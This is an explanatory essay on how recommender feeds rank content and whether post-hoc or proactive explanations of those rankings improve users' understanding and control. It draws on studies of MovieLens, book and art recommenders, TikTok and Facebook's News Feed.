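# Explaining Algorithmic Rankings to Users Before or After the Fact, and the Effect on User Agency

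## How ranking, explanations and user agency fit together

Social media feeds, video apps, online shops and search engines hold more than anyone could look through, so they put their contents in order. A recommender system scores each post, video, product or search result, usually differently for each user, and shows the highest-scoring items first. This order, called a ranking, strongly influences what people read, watch and buy.

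Many platforms also partly explain their rankings to users. A video may carry a line such as "you liked similar videos". A help page may list the signals that the platform counts, and a settings menu may let users turn some of them up or down. A post-hoc explanation is a reason given after the system has made the decision it describes. A proactive explanation is information about how a ranking works or will change, given before or while people use it. Both are meant to increase user agency, which is the ability to understand a ranking well enough to form an intention about it, and to carry that intention out.

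### From a catalogue to a feed

Most large recommenders work in three stages. Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a page from a course for engineers, illustrates them with YouTube. Candidate generation cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands, so it has to be fast. A more precise model then scores those candidates and selects about ten to show. Finally, re-ranking removes items the user has explicitly disliked, lifts fresher ones and adds variety. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, lists the platform's business objectives, including monetization, as another concern at this stage.

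The documentation that X (2026) published with the code for its "For You" feed shows the same steps in a working product. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, and adds posts from the rest of the network that resemble what the user has engaged with. For each post, a model then predicts the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to muting, blocking and reporting. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for actions such as blocking, and adds the results. Finally, it lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly.

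Language models have complicated this process but not replaced it. Some newer recommenders generate suggestions directly, but *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models mostly serve as one source of candidates for an ordinary ranker. OneRec, a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, has no separate stages, but it did best in a live test when another model picked from its 512 candidates. Time spent in the app then rose by 0.54%, compared with 0.01% when OneRec's own top results were shown directly to users.

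Candidate generation matters for explanations because users never see it happen. An item dropped at this stage gets no position and no explanation, and labels on the remaining items can't show users what is missing. Chen and colleagues trained a recommender for office products with a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct guesses. Of the products that people chose next and that had been among the model's top 500 candidates before this training, 22% were no longer in the top 500 afterwards.

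An item's position on the screen affects how much attention it gets, mostly without people noticing. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's r/popular feed, ten posts at a time, and asked them to pick one to three posts to read more about. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions to separate the effect of position from that of content. A post in the lower half of the list had about 40% lower odds of being selected than the same post at the top. When giving reasons for their choices, 4.6% of participants named position, while 94% named content. Position made no measurable difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made a post seemed.

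The experiment used static screenshots and told participants to choose something, so it doesn't show how steep the drop is in an endless personal feed. It does show that people can follow a ranking without knowing it. This also matters to engineers, because a click on the top item partly reflects its position. Google's *Scoring*, from the same course, suggests scoring every candidate as if it were in the top position.

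### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

Researchers use "post-hoc" in two senses and often conflate them. In the sense given above, it means that the user sees the explanation after the decision. It can also mean that a method separate from the ranking model produced the explanation. The survey *Explainable Recommendation* (2018) combines both senses in one definition, in which an independent explanation model supplies reasons after the recommendations have been made. *Explainability in Music Recommender Systems* (2022) uses only the second sense, and contrasts post-hoc explanations with intrinsic ones, where the model itself is the explanation.

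An explanation can be called "post-hoc" because the user sees it after the decision or because something other than the recommending model generated it, and either can be true without the other. *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender built on a language model that writes its reason before it names the item. A user who reads that reason next to the finished recommendation gets it after the decision, but it came from the same model that made the choice. Writing the reason first makes it possible that the reason drove the choice, but does not prove it. Conversely, a separate program could estimate, before the user taps anything, what a tap would do to the feed. It is clearest to keep "post-hoc" for timing and to call reasons that come from outside the model "separately generated".

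The origin of an explanation matters for its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what produced the ranking. A separately generated reason may be accurate, and *Explainable Recommendation* warns against assuming that such reasons are fake. But somebody has to check them against the model, and the checks can be loose. One method in that survey measures "fidelity" as the percentage of recommended items for which the explanation model can find an explanation. This measures coverage, so a method could score well with reasons unrelated to the ranking.

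Users are poorly placed to check explanations themselves. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain film recommendations, with or without access to the path by which the recommender had reached the film. Neither the 216 participants nor the 14 language models that rated the explanations could reliably detect non-factual content.

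### Timing and scope

Explanations also differ in scope. *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) calls an explanation local if it concerns an individual recommended item and global if it concerns the recommendation model as a whole. Local explanations tend to come after the ranking, like the line under a video, and global ones before it, like the help page.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, a 2017 paper on European data protection law, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that an explanation given before a decision can describe only the system in general. They treated this as nearly a matter of logic, because nobody can know the rationale of a decision that has not been made, but they allowed an exception for simple or linear models that the provider has fully disclosed. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the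 right to explanation*, replied that this exception is broad. Machine-learning systems are generally deterministic, meaning that the same model gives the same output for the same input, so anyone with a complete account of the system and the input data can work out the individual result.

For feeds, Selbst and Powles have the stronger argument in principle, but users almost never have a complete account of how the ranking works. X has published the form of its scoring formula, but *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, noted that the weights appeared to be missing. The company did publish a table of weights when it was still Twitter. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, pointed out that platforms often adjust such weights, so the table would stay useful only if Twitter kept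 it up to date. Users would also need more than the weights, because the predictions they multiply come from a large neural network.

The platform has the model and the data, so it can run the calculation for the user. It could offer a prospective explanation, which describes how a given action will change later recommendations. This explanation comes before the decision but can still concern one particular item. Global information can also come after the decision, as when a puzzling post sends someone to the help page. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the user's actions that would have altered a past ranking or will alter a future one.

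Feeds further blur the line between explanations before and after the fact because they re-rank continuously. An explanation of one ranking, such as "you liked similar videos", also comes before the next, so a user can read it as a hint about what another like will do. How useful the hint is depends on the explanation's fidelity to the ranking system. Settings that people adjust while scrolling fall in the middle of this cycle, and they inform users properly only if users can see the effect on the feed.

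### The parts of agency and their measures

*Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into two kinds. Perceptual agency suffers when a system hides how it arrives at recommendations, and behavioural agency suffers when users cannot shape them. Behavioural agency needs dividing further, because feeling in control of a ranking differs from being in control of it. Agency then has three parts: understanding, perceived control (how far users feel they can influence the ranking) and effective control (how far their actions change the ranking in the direction they intend).

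A prediction test measures understanding directly. Researchers give people an explanation, ask them which item will come first or what a like will change, and compare their answers with what the system does. Questionnaires are easier to run and more common. Wardatzky and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that the explanation "helps me understand why I saw this recommendation". Agreement shows that people feel they understand, but they may feel that way even when the reason given is invented. Two studies that both report better "understanding" may therefore have measured different things. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers on people who make decisions with AI help and judged the field's methods, including its metrics, to be at an early stage.

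Perceived control is a feeling, so a questionnaire suits it. Some researchers add interaction logs, which record what people do and how fast, and time estimation, on the theory that people who lose track of time were less aware of what they were doing. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, used all of these with 20 people aged 21 to 28, who browsed their own TikTok accounts in four versions of the web feed:

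- the ordinary feed, where videos start by themselves and the scroll never ends;
- a paginated feed, which paused after a fixed number of videos until the user asked for more;
- a click-to-play feed, where each video waited for a tap;
- a feed with both changes.

The researchers interrupted each session after 4 to 12 minutes. Participants then guessed how long it had lasted and filled in an 11-item scale of sense of agency. The average score was 4.56 for the ordinary feed and 5.25 for click-to-play, a clear difference. The combined version scored 5.20. Pagination alone scored 4.75, which could be chance. People overestimated the length of their sessions by an average of 271 seconds in the ordinary feed, 277 with pagination, 200 with click-to-play and 187 with both changes, but individual errors varied so much that these averages deserve little weight. They are also hard to interpret, because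 absorbed people usually underestimate time. Logged scrolling was slightly slower in the altered feeds, but this could also be chance. When asked, participants preferred pagination, because tapping every video broke the absorption that some of them wanted.

None of the four versions gave users a new way to influence which videos TikTok chose. Users gained control over playback, and their sense of agency increased. People can therefore score higher on an agency questionnaire without gaining any influence over the ranking.

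Effective control has to be measured from the feed itself, for example by checking whether an unwanted topic became rarer after the user objected to it. Ordinary users can hardly tell whether it did. *PILOT* (2025), a paper on feeds that users design themselves, observes that the effect of views, likes and comments on later recommendations is often difficult to see, and that some people form folk theories and change their behaviour to match. A feed also changes when its owner does nothing, so researchers need a comparison. In a sock-puppet audit, they run accounts with scripted behaviour, have some of them press a button or change a setting while others do not, and record what the platform shows each one. Interaction logs help less because they record that someone moved a slider, but not whether it changed the feed.

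### Three posts and one formula

A small example shows how these pieces fit. Suppose a feed has three candidate posts and scores them with the formula

score = 0.6 × predicted like + 0.4 × predicted comment

where each prediction is the probability that this user will like the post or comment on it. X's formula has the same form, with more actions in it. The last two columns give the scores after a like and after a change of settings, with everything else held fixed.

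| Post | Predicted like | Predicted comment | Score | Score after the user likes A | Score with the weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The feed shows A, then B, then C, with the post-hoc reason "popular near you" under A. This reason does not explain why A is on top, because the formula has no term for popularity nearby, and B and C may be just as popular there. The reason may well be true, and that popularity may even have got A into the pool of candidates. A faithful local explanation would compare A with B. A gains 0.06 on predicted likes and loses 0.04 on predicted comments, so it scores 0.02 higher.

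Now suppose the platform instead discloses that likes count for 60% of the score and comments for 40%. This global explanation is accurate, and users can learn from it what kind of post ranks well. To work out the order of these three posts, they also need the six predictions. With both the weights and the predictions, they can calculate the order before the feed appears, which is the case that Wachter and colleagues set aside as an exception.

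With a prospective explanation, the user would learn before liking A that the like will bring C to the top. The like raises the predicted probability that the user will like C from 0.25 to 0.40, perhaps because the two posts share a topic, and this raises C's score from 0.17 to 0.26. The user could not have learned this from the weights alone, because the like changes only the prediction. Someone who meant the like as a courtesy to a friend might then reconsider.

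Finally, the platform could let users set the weights themselves. If a user swaps them, so that comments count for 0.6 and likes for 0.4, A's score falls to 0.18 and B comes first. B's score stays at 0.20 because its two predictions are equal. But A and B change places only when likes count for less than half. A cautious user who lowers the weight on likes from 0.60 to 0.55, and raises the weight on comments to match, brings A down to 0.21 and sees the same order as before. Without an explanation of this threshold, one user may decide that the slider is broken, and another may feel in control just because there is a slider.

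### Help with acting, or a substitute for it

One of two common views on such features is that explanations equip users to act. Selbst and Powles take this view of automated decisions in general, judging an explanation by what it enables a person to do, such as contest the result. In *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) give a reason why controls alone are not enough. Before people can correct a choice that an AI system has made, they have to notice it and have enough context to judge it. On this view, the weights and the forecast in the three-post example make the slider usable.

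The rival position is that explanations lead users to accept a ranking instead of trying to change it. A plausible reason satisfies them, and a settings page reassures them that they could change the ranking if they wanted to. Platforms have a motive to offer nothing more. Park and colleagues present the reasons that Amazon and Instagram now show as a way to foster trust and increase engagement. The danger is a false sense of oversight, in which users believe they can check or steer a ranking when the interface does not let them.

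If explanations help people understand and influence the ranking, users who receive them should predict it better, and their feeds should change in the ways they wanted. If explanations mainly make people accept the ranking, users' ratings of trust and control should rise, but their predictions should not improve and their feeds should stay the same. A study that used only questionnaires would get much the same results in either case.

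## Reasons attached to movie and book recommendations

Computer programs gave reasons for individual pieces of advice long before feeds existed. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, trace the practice to early medical expert systems, which diagnosed patients by applying written rules. These programs could record which rules they had applied to a patient and show them to the doctor, who could judge whether they made sense.

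Many recommenders of the 1990s used collaborative filtering, which recommends things that people with similar tastes liked. Early versions found a user's "neighbours", the people whose past ratings most resembled the user's own, and combined their ratings of each item to predict the user's. The system could then show the neighbours' ratings of a film as the reason for recommending it. Online shops gave shorter explanations. By 1999, Amazon's book pages had a list headed "Customers who bought". A line or chart beside each item was easy to produce, and designers didn't have to explain the whole system.

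This form of explanation remained in use after the methods that had made it easy were replaced. Later recommenders represent users and items as long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, which offer little to show a customer. Jannach and colleagues describe how some designers turned to computing reasons separately from the recommendations. A shop can search its sales records for a pattern, such as two books that often sell together, and attach it to a book that a different model selected, so the customer reads the same kind of sentence as in 1999.

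### The chart that sold films

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl ran the first well-known comparison of such reasons in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000). They showed 21 kinds of explanation to 78 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. For each explanation, the users rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to see the recommended film.

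A simple bar chart that grouped the neighbours' ratings of the film into good, middling and bad scored highest, with an average of 5.25. Two control versions, which added no data to the recommendation, scored about 4.5. Some explanations scored lower, including the film's average rating among all users, at 3.94. A statement of how often MovieLens had correctly predicted the user's ratings in the past came second, at 5.19. It contained no information about the film, so willingness to see a film is clearly a poor measure of how much an explanation has taught someone about it.

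A second experiment tested whether explanations led MovieLens users to better choices. Users reported on films they had gone on to see, and the results did not show that explanations had made their decisions more accurate. Still, 86% of respondents to an exit survey wanted the site to add explanations permanently.

### Rating the same book twice

*Explaining Recommendations* (Bilgic and Mooney, 2005) distinguishes explanations that serve promotion, by getting the user to take the item, from those that serve satisfaction, by letting the user judge accurately how much they will like it.

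The experiment used a book recommender called LIBRA. Participants first rated some books they knew. The system then picked a new book for them and showed an explanation with the title and author hidden, and they rated the book from the explanation alone. Afterwards they read about the book on Amazon and rated it again. The measure was the first rating of the new book minus the second.

Suppose a reader sees a chart in which 23 of 33 neighbours liked the hidden book, and she gives it a 5. She then learns from the Amazon page that it is a long military history and lowers her rating to 3. The gap is 5 − 3 = +2. In the MovieLens experiment, a top rating would have counted as a success for the chart, but here it counts as two points of promotion. If a different explanation had led her to rate the book 3 at first, the gap would have been zero, and she would have known what she was getting, though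 the shop might have lost a sale. A first rating of 1 would have given a gap of −2, meaning the explanation undersold the book.

Thirty-four people, mostly students at the University of Texas at Austin, rated 53 recommendations on a five-point scale. They saw three styles of explanation.

| Style | What the reader saw | Mean rating from the explanation | Mean rating after examining the book | Mean gap |
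|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Words from the book's description that matched the reader's tastes | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.00 |
| Influence | Books the reader had rated earlier, with the effect of each on this recommendation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.00 |
| Neighbour | The bar chart that had done best on MovieLens | 4.49 | 3.75 | +0.74 |

The chart of neighbours' ratings, which had been the most effective at persuading people to see a movie, led people to overrate books by about three quarters of a point. It also drew similar ratings for nearly every book. A collaborative recommender selects items that the neighbours liked, so their chart looks good for almost any recommendation and does little to help people tell good picks from bad ones.

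A mean gap of zero doesn't show that individual readers rated books accurately, because one reader who overrates a book by two points and another who underrates one by two points average out to zero. Bilgic and Mooney therefore checked whether the two ratings were correlated. Keyword explanations produced the highest correlation, but it was modest. Readers who saw them neither overrated nor underrated books on average, but got only a rough idea of each book. The second rating was also based on a shop's description, because readers didn't have time to read the books.

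Gedikli and colleagues later repeated the procedure with films, in a study that Jannach and colleagues summarise. Each of 105 participants rated films using one of ten explanation types, then rated them again after seeing full details and a trailer, without being told that they were the same films. Tag clouds, which display a film's features as a cluster of words, produced a gap close to zero between the two ratings and, this time, a high correlation. The largest overestimates came from stating how many other users had given the film four stars or more. The tag clouds were more informative but took participants significantly longer to use.

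### Accepting the pictures without trusting the system

Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of transparency on trust in and acceptance of a content-based art recommender*, found that an explanation can increase either trust in a recommender or acceptance of its suggestions without increasing the other, though designers often hope for both. Their system suggested works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam that shared properties, such as artist or theme, with works the user had rated highly. Sixty people used it to choose six artworks for a short talk about their own taste. One group had a "why?" link under each suggestion, which listed the shared properties. Another saw the system's confidence as a percentage, and a third saw neither.

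People with the "why?" link put more of the system's suggestions into their final six, with a median of two compared with one in the group without explanations. But they did not trust the system significantly more or consider it more competent. The researchers also offered a hypothetical free print, which people could choose either from three works picked by the system or from a catalogue with a two-minute limit. Ten of the 19 people with explanations chose the system's selection, as did 11 of the 22 without. The percentages had no significant effect on any measure, and several people complained that the percentages did not match their interest in the works.

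The result on acceptance needs some caution because the researchers excluded people in the "why?" group who never used the link. This left only people curious enough to click, and they did not filter the comparison group this way.

The study also tested understanding by asking people to describe how the system worked and scoring their answers. Among the 21 people whose answers the researchers analysed, those who were given explanations described the system more accurately. How well these 21 people thought they understood the system was unrelated to their scores (a correlation of 0.005).

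A companion paper, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence of a content-based recommender* (Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues, 2008), suggests that the flat trust scores may not mean the explanations failed. Users' opinions of the system's competence matched its actual competence only when they could see the reasons for its recommendations. If explanations show some people that the system suits them and others that it doesn't, the average opinion may not change even though each person's opinion becomes better founded. A company that looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the explanations had no effect.

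### Users' own reasons for choosing a film

In the art experiment, Cramer and colleagues also asked people why they found their six chosen works interesting. People often mentioned colours, a sense of movement or a family story instead of the artists and themes the system relied on. *User Perception of Recommendation Explanation* (2023) compared such personal reasons with a system's explanations more systematically, using 39 people and 310 pairings of a person with a recommended film. Participants first saw only a title and a poster, then several explanations one after another, and then the film's full details. They then wrote down why they did or did not want to watch it, which the paper calls a self-explanation. They also marked each attribute of the film, such as its director or genre, as a positive, neutral or negative influence on their decision.

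People liked explanations that matched these reasons. Content-based explanations mention one attribute of the film. About 90% of those that satisfied the user named an attribute the user had marked as positive, compared with 14% of those that dissatisfied the user. Most of the other dissatisfying explanations named something the user didn't care about. Users most often complained that the information meant nothing to them, as when the reason was an actor they had never heard of. With explanations of the form "people who like this film also like that one", 63% of the complaints were that the two films had no obvious similarity.

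In the same study, 16 other people looked through participants' past ratings and wrote recommendations by hand. These satisfied users more than any of the automatic ones. They raised willingness to watch the film from 3.24 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, while naming a random attribute lowered it. The writers mostly described the film's plot, genre and feel, and two thirds of their explanations used more than one kind of information.

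*User Perception of Recommendation Explanation* uses "information accuracy" to mean how well an explanation matches a user's own reasons. This is easily confused with fidelity, which is how well an explanation reflects the way the recommender chose the item. The films in this study came from a model that learned from ratings alone, so "directed by Alfred Hitchcock" could match a user's reason for watching a film even though the model never used directors to select it.

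Self-explanations are an imperfect standard because participants wrote them after reading all the explanations, which may have suggested some of the answers. People also overlook influences on their choices, such as a post's position in the Reddit experiment by Chan and colleagues. Self-explanations are therefore good evidence of what people want to know about a film, but weaker evidence of what influenced their choice.

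The samples in this research are also unusual. Most participants in both the book experiment and the 2023 film study were students, and Cramer and colleagues recruited theirs through their own professional and personal networks. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 124 papers from 2017 to 2022, containing 158 user studies, and found that participants typically came from specific groups that do not necessarily resemble the systems' users. The studies' methods varied too much to pool their results into an overall estimate. The findings on promotion are probably more reliable in direction than in size, since the book and film experiments agree on the direction.

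### Does a persuasive reason reduce agency?

Companies have good reason to prefer persuasive explanations. In the *Report on the 1st Workshop on Measuring the Quality of Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Piscopo, Inel and colleagues, 2022), one speaker said explanations could increase clicks by up to 40%, and another participant called persuasiveness an important goal for any commercial system.

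The argument against persuasive reasons is that a person needs a fair idea of what a film is like to form an intention about it. A chart that adds three quarters of a point to everything distorts that idea before the person decides, so the choice is free only in a limited sense. Tailoring makes this worse. Wardatzky and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations matched to people's personalities got them interested in films they had not wanted to see. In another, on music, participants were not very good at judging which kind of justification would persuade them most, so they would have struggled to guard against it.

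An explanation can persuade people by giving them true information. The handwritten recommendations in the 2023 study made people keener on the films and also brought their expectations closer to the opinion they held after reading the full details. A gap between people's expectations and their later judgement damages their agency, so greater enthusiasm does no harm if the film deserves it.

The same reasoning shows how an explanation can increase agency by putting someone off a film. A person who rates a film 2 from its keywords, and would have rated it 2 after reading everything about it, has saved the time it takes to watch it. The two-rating test counts this explanation as a full success, while a count of clicks records a failure. Piscopo and colleagues report a study of spoken product recommendations in which sentences from customer reviews helped people decide well and understand the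 system, but did not make them more inclined to buy, so a company that kept only the explanations with the most clicks would discard those sentences.

Rejecting a film is a small kind of agency because it does not change the recommender. Some of the museum users tried to influence what the system suggested. When they saw from the "why?" link that their high ratings for Asian art were bringing in more of it, they rated some Asian works lower than they otherwise would have, to keep their suggestions varied. Cramer and colleagues relied on users' reports of doing this and did not measure whether it worked. The controls were crude, and a single low rating sometimes removed every work with the same themes. Some people became afraid to correct the system in case they lost pictures they would have liked.

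Few researchers have followed this up. Jannach and colleagues report that, in a review of more than 200 papers on explanations, only seven focused on letting users tell the system it was wrong. Wardatzky and colleagues found that the papers in their own survey tested this ability by measuring how much control users felt they had.

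## Explaining Facebook's News Feed before and after ranking

Visitors to a film recommendation site know that it is recommending films, but nothing in News Feed, the stream of posts on Facebook's main page, showed users that a program was choosing the posts. Many took the feed for a record of whatever their friends had been posting, so they had to learn that posts were being selected before they could ask why a particular one appeared.

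Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, revealed the program's choices after the fact by showing people everything their friends had posted next to the posts that had reached their feed. Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, gave people general explanations of the feed, which anyone could read before opening it.

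### Everything their friends had posted

Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. The interviews ran from April to November 2013, according to Social Science Space. The researchers chose participants to roughly match the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. The sample was not random, and 21 of the 40 worked or studied at the University of Illinois.

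To find out who knew about the filtering without revealing it, the interviewers asked participants whether a public story posted by an imaginary friend called Sarah would appear in their News Feed. They also asked whether participants ever missed stories, and why. Twenty-five people, or 62.5%, believed that every post from their friends and the pages they followed reached their feed. Some of the same researchers had reported even lower awareness a year earlier. *A Path to Understanding the Effects of Algorithm Awareness* (Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues, 2014) reported, based on early survey results, that fewer than 25% of regular users knew about the filtering. Neither figure is a reliable national estimate.

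People who did not know about the filter found other explanations for missing posts. Many blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. Seven people had assumed that friends whose posts Facebook hid didn't post, and a few thought that a friend had left the site. Others believed that friends had chosen not to share things with them. The paper's title comes from a woman who had never seen a certain person's posts and had concluded that the two of them weren't close.

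The researchers then opened FeedVis, a program they had built to collect up to a week of posts from all of a participant's friends. The left column listed every post, and the right column listed only those that Facebook had put in the participant's feed. Shown posts had a blue background in both columns, so the hidden ones stood out in white on the left. A second screen grouped friends by the share of their posts that had appeared in the feed: "rarely shown" (at most 10%), "sometimes shown" (about half) and "mostly shown" (at least 90%).

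FeedVis listed posts by time, so users could see which posts Facebook had left out but not how Facebook had ordered the rest. FeedVis also counted a post as shown if it was anywhere in the feed, even if the user had stopped scrolling before reaching it.

Fifteen of the 25 people who had not known about the filter were very surprised by the length of the left column. Nineteen of the 40 participants were dissatisfied or angry about missing posts, and missing posts from close friends and family upset people most. One participant found a hidden post by a friend who needed support, and said they would have replied to it. Nine people thought Facebook should not choose for them.

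The anger often faded as people read on. Many of the hidden posts were birthday greetings, or likes and comments that friends had exchanged with other people. By the end of the study, 21 participants had come to appreciate the filter. They had seen the rejected posts and could judge whether they wanted them, which a reassuring sentence about relevance would not have allowed. Their approval is therefore not clear evidence that explanations make people accept a ranking instead of trying to change it.

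### Moving friends and moving posts

FeedVis also let participants mark what they would change. They moved an average of 43% of their friends to a different one of the three groups. Given twenty randomly chosen posts, ten shown and ten hidden, they switched an average of 17%, or three to four posts.

Eslami and colleagues took the 43% as a sign that the algorithm poorly captured how people felt about their friends. The much lower figure for posts suggests that people also judge friends and posts by different standards. Suppose a man's brother mostly posts birthday greetings to colleagues. The man moves his brother to "mostly shown" because he is family, but is happy to leave the greetings hidden when he sees them one by one. Facebook could not follow both choices. A settings page that lists friends may therefore produce quite a different feed from one that lists posts, even if the same person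 fills in both.

The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the friend groups left out friends with an intermediate share of posts shown, such as 30%, and the twenty posts did not reflect the ratio of shown to hidden posts in anyone's feed. Still, the task produced a record of what people wanted the system to do differently, which the film studies mostly lacked.

### Reading about the feed in general

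Facebook started publishing general explanations while the FeedVis interviews were under way. *Announcing News Feed FYI* (2013) introduced a series of blog posts about major ranking updates and the reasons for them. The company put the series on its blog for businesses, where ordinary users were unlikely to see it. Eslami and colleagues were sceptical of help pages and blogs for this reason, and because they thought such pages contained too little information to teach people much.

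In an online experiment, Rader and colleagues tested how general explanations of the News Feed algorithm affect people who read them. They varied the explanation and measured participants' beliefs and judgments about the feed. According to a reader's notes on jzhao.xyz, they distinguish "how" explanations from "why" explanations. A "how" explanation describes the system's reasoning and the data it uses, for example that the feed favours friends whose posts the user often comments on. A "why" explanation justifies the system by its purpose without disclosing how it works, for example that Facebook wants people to see the posts that matter most to them.

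The outcomes included participants' awareness of how the system worked, and their ability to judge whether the feed was biased and whether they could control what they saw. Participants also judged whether the feed's output was correct, and how sensible and consistent its behaviour was. Every type of explanation raised awareness and helped people judge bias and control, but helped less with judging whether the feed was correct, sensible or consistent.

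A likely reason is that the explanations described the feed only in general, as *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (2018) points out. They can teach a reader that a program selects posts and that comments influence its choices. From this, the reader can reasonably conclude that the selection might be biased and that users have some influence. But to judge whether the program selected the right posts on a particular morning, the reader would need to see that morning's posts, including the rejected ones. FeedVis showed users those posts but did not explain the rules for selecting them.

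The gain in awareness is less impressive than it appears. If a "why" explanation discloses nothing about the mechanism, people who feel more aware of how the system works have probably learned only that an algorithm exists and what its owner says it is for. That is useful to know, especially for people like the 25 in Illinois, but a platform could produce the same gain with a paragraph about its good intentions. The result on control is similarly limited because it concerns people's beliefs about their control, which may be wrong.

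There is still a case for explaining an algorithm's purpose. Hamilton and colleagues argued that revealing the process alone would not establish trust, because users would also need to know the goals behind its design. Someone who learns that comments count for a lot may want to know whether Facebook counts them because people enjoy discussions or because arguments keep them on the site. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults compared news feeds they had curated with one designed to maximise engagement. They saw the engagement feed as biased, and reasoned that its algorithm promoted provocative posts even when users would rather see something else. Their judgment of the posts depended partly on what they thought the feed's purpose was. Pride in the feeds they had curated may also have influenced it.

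### A missing post and a reason for a visible one

Suppose a woman sees two of the ten posts her sister made this week in her News Feed. The table shows what the woman would learn from different explanations, assuming they are all accurate.

| What she sees | What she learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A label under each of the two posts: "You often comment on her posts" | One reason why these two posts got in | That there were eight others |
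| A general explanation: the feed favours people whose posts you comment on | What she could do to see more of someone | How much of her sister's week she has missed |
| All ten posts, with eight marked as hidden | What she missed, which she can now read | Why Facebook hid the eight posts, and how to prevent it |

The labels could even mislead her. They are true, but they suggest that the feed favors her sister, so she may assume she is keeping up with her sister's posts. Checking each label's fidelity would not reveal the problem, because it concerns posts without labels. The list of all ten posts corrects the mistake, even though it gives no reasons.

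Showing users what a ranking left out explains the ranking's effect, while giving a reason explains part of its cause. The effect is easier for an outsider to establish. Facebook used close to 100,000 factors to choose posts at the time, so a full account of why it had hidden even one post would have been unreadable. FeedVis did not need to model these factors because it only compared the list of all posts with the list of posts Facebook showed. Its accuracy depended only on whether both lists were complete, and they nearly were, though Facebook's data service occasionally failed to return a post.

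Users are unlikely to ask why a post was left out of their feed. The Facebook users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) most wanted explanations when a recommendation was unexpected or unfamiliar, or when boring content kept coming back. They wanted the explanations to be short and non-technical. In each case, they were reacting to posts they could see. Because users don't see omitted posts, a platform that explains only on request will seldom explain an omission.

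*Know you algorithm*, a legal article on personalised news, argues that it is especially important for media organisations to explain how an algorithm affects a user's whole news diet, and that explanations of individual decisions face practical and normative barriers. The FeedVis screen that grouped friends by how often they appeared gave this broader kind of explanation, summarising a week of choices that users could not have noticed individually.

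### Folk theories

Users who know that a feed is filtered, but not how, tend to develop what researchers call folk theories, which are informal beliefs about how a ranking works. People form these beliefs from experience and then act on them. The FeedVis participants formed such theories as they looked through the program's screens, and a later paper on the interviews, *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, identified ten of them.

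Participants who already knew about the filter came to the study with their own theories about how it worked. One avoided interacting with certain people so that their posts would disappear. Another believed that unfollowing someone made room for a new person to show up. A third thought that a picture posted without a comment was less likely to reach friends' feeds. A few commented on their own posts to spread them further.

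Most of these 15 people had discovered the filter for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that there was too much material on Facebook to fit in a feed. Only three had learned of it from other people or the news. On average, the 15 opened Facebook about 27 times a day, compared with 7 times for those who didn't know about the filter. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about it, partly because Facebook showed page managers how many people each post had reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference to whether participants knew.

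Eslami and colleagues concluded that people have to engage actively with a feed to learn about its algorithm without outside help. Knowing about the algorithm could also lead people to engage more, since it gives them more reason to adjust settings. But the page managers had a kind of explanation built into the product. Facebook's figures showed them how its ranking had treated their own posts, and they guessed that it treated other people's posts the same way.

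Folk theories can be wrong in ways that affect other people. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on users who blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures. The mothers were not posting that many, but the algorithm kept showing the pictures because they were popular.

A folk theory can also be wrong about who controls the feed. CJR's *Study: Readers are hungry for news feed transparency* (2017) describes 13 focus groups that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran in four American towns and cities. A participant in Indiana insisted that the feed was a matter of personal choice, because users decide whom to follow. One in New York said that friends, not Facebook, controlled the feed. People who hold either belief have little reason to ask for more control over the ranking.

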